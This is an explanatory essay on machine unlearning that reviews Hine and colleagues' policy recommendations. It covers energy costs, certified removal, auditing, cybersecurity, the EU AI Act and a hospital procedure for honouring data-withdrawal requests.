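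The study's estimate for training that transformer is 192 pounds. Strubell and colleagues took the power drawn by the hardware, about 1.515 kilowatts, and the 84 hours that training took. They multiplied by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overheads, then by 0.954, the average pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of American electricity:

$$1.515 \times 84 \times 1.58 \times 0.954 \approx 192$$

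This is about a tenth of one passenger's emissions from flying between New York and San Francisco. The figure of 626,155 pounds is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find a good one. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would need 274,120 hours on the same hardware, more than 3,000 times as long as training the transformer once.

The estimate for the search was much too high. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), it overstated the energy use by a factor of 18.7 for an average organisation, and the emissions by a factor of 88 for an efficient one such as Google. Dividing the emissions estimate by 88 gives about 7,100 pounds. Developers also usually run such a search only once for a type of problem and then reuse the design. A company that retrains its model to honour a deletion request already has its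 design, so the emissions from the search are irrelevant to how much unlearning would save.

The error does not refute the argument, since today's chatbots are vastly larger than that transformer and retraining one takes far more energy. But Hine and colleagues don't measure how much energy unlearning uses, and the evidence on speed is mixed. When Warnecke and colleagues removed 100 features from a spam filter, retraining took 1.52 seconds and their fastest update took 0.04 seconds. Their more accurate update took 5.42 seconds, over three times as long as retraining. On census data, that same update was 98 times as fast as retraining. Running time is only a rough guide to energy, because different methods may use different hardware. Hine and colleagues acknowledge that some methods need so much computation that they lose part of the savings, and that small companies may be unable to use them.

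The energy saving also depends on what a company would otherwise do. If it would have retrained a large model for every request, an unlearning method that uses little energy could save a lot. Unlearning could add to the company's energy use if it would otherwise have waited to honour requests in the next planned version, or refused to retrain because of the cost, as French guidance may allow. The environmental case is strongest where the law requires a company to remove the data's influence promptly.

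### Which filters serve which class

The third OECD principle concerns transparency and explainability. Hine and colleagues think unlearning offers people some high-level transparency by giving them a say in what a model learns from. They also suggest, more tentatively, that it could help researchers see inside black-box models. That idea comes from Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*.

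An image classifier contains many filters, small sets of parameters that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. Poppi and colleagues attached a switch to each filter, with a value between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and gave every class its own row of settings. They trained only the switches. For the "dog" row, training rewarded settings that made the model fail on dogs but still recognise everything else, while keeping as many filters on as possible. The filters switched off in that row are therefore those that matter most for recognising dogs. When a user chooses any class, the model behaves as if it had forgotten only that class.

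To check that the settings are informative, the researchers switched filters on or off in order of importance and measured how the model's confidence changed. They tested several kinds of network on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

This is a weak form of unlearning. The original parameters never change, so the influence of the dog pictures remains, and turning all the switches back on restores the full model. The method is closer to output suppression, although it acts inside the network. It is more useful for studying the network, because it links particular filters to particular classes. But a list of the filters involved in all loan refusals would not tell an applicant why the model refused them. Hine and colleagues rightly call the work "nascent" and ask for more research.

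### Accountability and *carte blanche*

Hine and colleagues divide accountability into two kinds. Proactive accountability means following the rules while designing, building and running a system. Reactive accountability means being able to demonstrate that compliance when something goes wrong. They argue that unlearning supports proactive accountability by letting a company correct data problems throughout a model's life, and reactive accountability by helping people who were harmed obtain a remedy.

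Unlearning is more convincing as a remedy than as a way to demonstrate compliance, at least when it works. If a model has learned a false accusation, removing it helps the victim in a way that an apology or a fine cannot. But an investigator who wants to know why a model treated someone unfairly needs the model as it was at the time, and unlearning changes it.

Unlearning may also weaken proactive accountability, by making it cheaper to break the rules and deal with complaints later. Suppose asking permission costs a company \$5 per picture, one artist in a hundred would complain about unauthorised use, and honouring a complaint by retraining costs \$10,000. Taking a picture without permission then costs the company \$100 on average, so it is cheaper to ask. If unlearning reduces the cost of honouring a complaint to \$100, the average falls to \$1, and it is cheaper not to ask.

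This is the danger behind Hine and colleagues' warning about *carte blanche*. They say companies must comply with copyright and other laws from the start and must not use unlearning to escape responsibility for data they should never have used. Fines or damages for taking the data could restore the incentive to ask permission, but only if regulators and courts impose them even after the company has removed the data.

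Hine and her co-authors give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators that turned out to contain images of child abuse. A developer that removed the influence of those images would have a better model, but would still be accountable for having trained on them.

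## The six policy recommendations and whether they can be carried out

Hine and colleagues give each of their six recommendations a short paragraph, starting with what users see and ending with the law. They assign most of the work to the companies that train or run models. Regulators would encourage unlearning and, with auditors, check that it has worked.

### Requests and records

On accessibility, Hine and co-authors recommend that companies make unlearning easy to understand and request, with clear interfaces, standard procedures and a dedicated channel for requests and appeals. Companies should not hide the request form behind many web pages or charge an exorbitant fee, and they should tell people plainly whether the unlearning worked.

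An online form is easy to build, but many organisations struggle to handle the requests that come through it, even when they only have to delete ordinary records. In February 2026 the EDPB announced the results of a joint exercise in which 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The 764 organisations that responded ranged from small businesses to large companies and public bodies. The authorities found seven recurring problems, including missing internal procedures, too little information for individuals and difficulty deleting data from backups. Some organisations used poor anonymisation techniques instead of deleting the data. The announcement does not cover AI models, but a company that can't find someone's record in its backups is unlikely to know which of its models were trained on it.

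The second recommendation covers transparency, explainability and recordkeeping. Before unlearning anything, a company should assess how the unlearning is likely to affect accuracy, bias and legal compliance, and explain this at several levels of complexity. It should also compare the energy needed for unlearning and for retraining. Side effects differ between methods and between groups of people, so a company will often have to test the unlearning on a copy of the model first.

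Hine and co-authors also recommend that companies keep a secure history of every version of the training data. This could defeat the purpose of a deletion request, because the old versions still contain the deleted record. A company could instead log each deleted record's identifier, its deletion date and the models trained on it. The log would show which models need attention, but an auditor could not use it to rerun the original training.

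### Accuracy and "completeness"

The accuracy recommendation requires companies to carry out impact assessments and set benchmarks case by case, so that unlearning does not make a model unacceptably inaccurate or unfair. One suggested benchmark is "completeness", which Hine and colleagues describe as how similar the model is after unlearning to the original model. They cite Cao and Yang, who define it differently, as the percentage of test inputs for which the unlearned system and a retrained system make the same prediction, whether or not it is correct.

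Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 test emails, and a filter retrained without one customer's messages would sort 20 of them differently. If the company ignores the customer's deletion request, its unchanged filter scores 100 per cent on Hine and colleagues' version of the benchmark, which compares it with the original filter. It scores 98 per cent on Cao and Yang's correct version, which compares it with the retrained filter. Even that score looks excellent, because removing a few records rarely changes most predictions. A useful test therefore needs inputs that resemble the deleted data.

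The mistake may come from a later passage in which Cao and Yang summarise their experiments as comparing predictions "before and after unlearning". A comparison with the original model can't show that the new model has forgotten anything, but it is useful for finding accidental damage to knowledge the model should have kept, which is the main concern of this recommendation.

Retraining is an imperfect benchmark when the training data contain near-copies of the deleted record. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues built training sets with several altered or paraphrased copies of each target picture or question, then unlearned only the target. Traces of the target's influence survived in most cases, even after they retrained an image model from scratch. They count this as a failure of unlearning, though the traces come from records that nobody asked to remove. A company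 that wants to satisfy the person making the request should look for near-copies before unlearning the record.

### What a certificate would guarantee

The fourth recommendation is that unlearning "must be 'certifiable'", so that the people affected know that it is complete and that the model closely resembles one never trained on the data. Hine and colleagues take the idea from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that unlearning produces a model in some set $S$, and $Q(S)$ the probability that retraining without the forget set does. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every possible set $S$,

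$$P(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}Q(S)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad Q(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}P(S)+\delta$$

The set might contain every model that calls Dorian, the falsely accused man in the earlier example, a fraudster. In this illustration, $\delta$, a small allowance for exceptions, is zero, and 10 per cent of retrained models would call him a fraudster. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, so between 9.0 and 11.1 per cent of unlearned models would do so. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 2.72 and the range is 3.7 to 27.2 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the unlearning is exact.

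Elsewhere in their paper, Hine and colleagues explain "certifiable" as a guarantee that the model is within a certain threshold of the *performance* of a model trained without the data. This is a much weaker condition than Guo and colleagues' guarantee, which covers every difference between the models. Two models can each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly while only one of them recites a customer's phone number, so a regulator that tested only performance could certify a model that still leaked the data.

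Guo and colleagues worked out their method for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression. Training finds the parameters $w^*$ with the lowest error. When someone asks for a record to be removed, the company estimates in one step where the lowest point would be without it:

$$w^{-} = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope of the error, and $H$ describes the curvature of the error on the remaining data. The estimate is usually slightly off, and even a tiny discrepancy can reveal that the record was in the training data. In one of their examples, each record has its own parameter, which is exactly zero if the model was never trained on that record. If an unlearning method leaves the parameter at 0.001, anyone who inspects it can tell that the record was used. The company therefore has to add random noise during the original training, before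 anyone requests a deletion, to hide such discrepancies later.

The calculation works because the error of these models is convex, meaning it forms a bowl with a single lowest point. The company can then prove how far its estimate is from where retraining would have ended. A neural network's error has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods still require convexity or a unique lowest point, and only a few recent ones require neither.

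Guo and colleagues' method is also hard to use on large models because $H$ has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have $10^{18}$ entries. Other certified methods avoid this calculation, but Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, consider certified unlearning for deep networks too experimental to serve as a regulatory baseline in the near future. If regulators took "must be certifiable" literally, retraining, which meets the definition trivially, would be the only option for most large models.

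### Checking from outside

Hine and colleagues also want users, regulators and auditors to have tools to verify that unlearning succeeded. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify this by examining the finished model's parameters, because different datasets can produce the same parameters.

Different batches of training examples can change a model's parameters in almost the same way. A dishonest company could therefore take its original training log and replace every batch containing the unwanted record with one that lacks the record but has nearly the same effect. It could then present the forged log as proof of retraining, although it never changed the model. An inspector who reruns the logged steps has to tolerate small discrepancies, because different hardware rounds numbers differently,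 so the forgery can pass. Thudi and colleagues showed that such substitutions are possible with standard models and datasets. They conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about which algorithm it ran, and they suggest verifiable computation, a way of proving that a computer carried out a program correctly.

The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition fits this conclusion because it describes a random procedure, not one particular model. An auditor therefore can't determine $\varepsilon$ from the model a company has released. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" because the retrained model needed for the comparison is unknown. It proposes a statistical test of independence that doesn't require a retrained model.

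Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead test the procedure by running it repeatedly. They take a pool of data batches, choose half at random, train a model on these and the rest of the data, and then unlearn the chosen half. An auditor sees the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in its training data. If unlearning works well, the guesses should be right about half the time. The more often they are right, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be.

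The researchers ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on text by Shakespeare. For certified methods, the test gave very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, consistent with their guarantees. For popular methods without a guarantee, the bounds often exceeded 50 to 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 offers no protection, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

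Such an audit can refute a company's claim but can't prove it, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. It also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which for a large model would take far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. A regulator could more realistically audit a method on small models and then check that companies run it as described, though a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

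*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) builds the audit into the model. It adds a small set of adjustable parameters to an image classifier, together with secret matrices called passports. Each passport makes the model behave as if it had forgotten particular classes or pictures. An authority that holds the private parts of the system can reconstruct the passport from the released model and confirm that the company applied the right one. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs. The check is quick, but it confirms only that the company installed a certain configuration. That configuration is trained to shift predictions away from the forgotten classes without changing the underlying parameters, so the authority may only be certifying that the model suppresses certain outputs.

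For now, the most credible certificate would cover a procedure that removes data by design, such as retraining or the sharding method SISA. An inspector would watch the company follow the procedure, or a cryptographic proof would show that it had.

### Protecting the process

For cybersecurity, Hine and colleagues recommend that companies monitor unlearning for attacks, look for signs of poisoned data, limit the information available to attackers and reduce the influence of individual records. Monitoring is feasible, although some harmful deletion requests look like ordinary ones.

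Limiting information is harder to reconcile with certifiability, because outsiders need access to check the unlearning. An attacker who can query the model before and after a deletion can compare the outputs to work out what the company removed. Unlearning too thoroughly is also risky. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) explain in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that if a model does unusually badly on one record, this may reveal that the record was once in the training data. Removing some records can also make others easier to expose.

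A company could follow the suggestion to reduce the influence of individual records by using differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained this way already satisfies the definition of certified removal, so the company need not alter it when someone asks for deletion. But most such models lose a significant amount of accuracy. Differential privacy also has to be in place from the start, so a company that builds on someone else's finished model can't use it.

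### Incentives and the EU AI Act

The last recommendation, enforceability, is for regulators. They could make unlearning a privacy standard in assessments of whether a product complies with the law, include it in a certification scheme for trustworthy AI, or encourage it through self-regulation, for instance by adding it to the European Commission's 2020 assessment list for trustworthy AI.

Marino and colleagues examine in detail how this might work under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 and find six possible uses for unlearning, each with unsolved problems. The act places its strictest demands on "high-risk" systems and on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety or society.

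| Use of unlearning | Relevant duty under the act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Improving accuracy | High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate | Developers lack reliable ways to find the faulty data |
| Reducing bias | Providers must reduce risks of discrimination | Unlearning cannot add missing data, and bias is hard to measure |
| Preventing leaks of confidential data | Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity | Methods often fail against new attacks and may expose other records |
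| Repairing poisoned models | Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity | Bad data are hard to find, and most current methods fail |
| Preventing other harmful outputs | Providers must reduce risks to health, safety and rights, and systemic risks | A dangerous concept has no clear forget set, and a model may reconstruct it from other data |
| Respecting copyright | Providers of general-purpose models need a copyright policy | Unlearning cannot undo a breach during training, and similar outputs may come from other works |

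Marino and colleagues believe researchers and lawmakers can close these gaps together. They ask researchers for better ways to find the data that need removing and to control side effects. They ask lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply and to settle open questions, such as whether a company that corrects a faulty dataset must also correct the models it trained on that data.

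Their optimism is easier to share for some uses of unlearning than for others. Research may well produce better ways of finding mislabelled data. But it can't help when the problem is missing data, as in the Google Photos case. Nor can it undo a copyright breach if, as Marino and colleagues assume, the breach happened when the company trained on a work whose owner had opted out.

They also show that not every use needs a certificate. If a company unlearns mislabelled scans to make a diagnostic system more accurate, it can measure whether accuracy improved. Strict proof matters most when someone has a right to have their data removed. Hine and colleagues' recommendation would be more practical if it made this distinction.

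In the United States, Hine and colleagues hoped that unlearning could help enforce the privacy provisions of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four months after their paper appeared. Their broader suggestion that American companies adopt unlearning voluntarily did not depend on the order.

A certification scheme would also have little to build on. Porter and colleagues looked at the AI Act and US Food and Drug Administration guidance on planned changes to medical AI. Both contain general requirements, such as traceability and risk management, that arguably extend to unlearning, but neither sets a concrete standard for showing that unlearning worked safely. They describe two general frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, as templates for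 governance, and note that benchmarks for unlearning in healthcare have not been developed.

### Copies in other people's hands

The six recommendations deal mainly with a company and its own model. But many companies adapt models that others have trained, combine them and pass them on. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark", because participants in the supply chain usually know only their immediate neighbours. A person who complains about a customer-service chatbot may not know which company trained the underlying model, and that company may not know the chatbot exists.

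The original developer's duties depend on how it shared the model. If it kept the model on its own servers and sold access, it has to update only one copy. If it gave the model to known customers, the GDPR requires it to tell them about the erasure request unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under the French regulator's guidance, it would also send them a new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. If it published the model, it must take reasonable steps to inform others, but it can hardly reach everyone. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, more than a billion times.

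Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. An update would not fix models that others had already built from the old version. It could even leave the person who asked for erasure worse off, since anyone with both versions could compare them to look for the deleted data. Companies that release models publicly therefore need to take more care over training data beforehand, because they cannot count on unlearning to correct mistakes.

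### A procedure for hospitals

Porter and colleagues, who work in Australian research institutes and hospitals, credit Hine and colleagues with making the ethical case for unlearning, but say health services still need concrete decisions. They propose that hospitals include unlearning in their contracts with suppliers. A supplier would have to record which data went into which version of a model, state how it would remove data and how quickly, and be able to restore an earlier version if something went wrong.

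Suppose a patient withdraws from a data programme that a hospital used to train a model for detecting sepsis. Under their plan, the hospital would:

1. log the request and check that it is valid;
2. identify every model and service that the data affected;
3. decide whether to keep using them in the meantime;
4. set the required strength of removal and the largest acceptable loss of performance;
5. choose a method and record why;
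6. carry out the unlearning in a controlled environment;
7. test the result, including on vulnerable groups of patients, and go back to the old version or escalate if it fails;
8. release the new version, tell clinicians what has changed and monitor it.

This puts much of Hine and colleagues' advice on records, accuracy and transparency into an order staff can follow, and makes a named committee responsible for the result. Its rule for choosing a method is that small models should normally be retrained in full, and systems where many deletions are expected should use sharding from the start. When a patient has withdrawn consent, approximate unlearning may not be good enough, and the hospital may have to retrain the model or retire it.

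Where possible, Porter and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by keeping patient records in a separate store that the model draws on to answer questions. Removing a patient's data then mostly means deleting documents, although copies may remain in logs or in data used to adapt the model.

No hospital has yet tested the whole plan, which would be expensive. Porter and colleagues fear that wealthy health systems will insist on models that can unlearn, while suppliers sell models that cannot to poorer countries, where patients would have rights they could not exercise. Strict rules everywhere could prevent those countries from obtaining medical AI. Porter and colleagues recommend requirements proportionate to the risk, with shared tests and contract templates so that each hospital does not have to develop its own.
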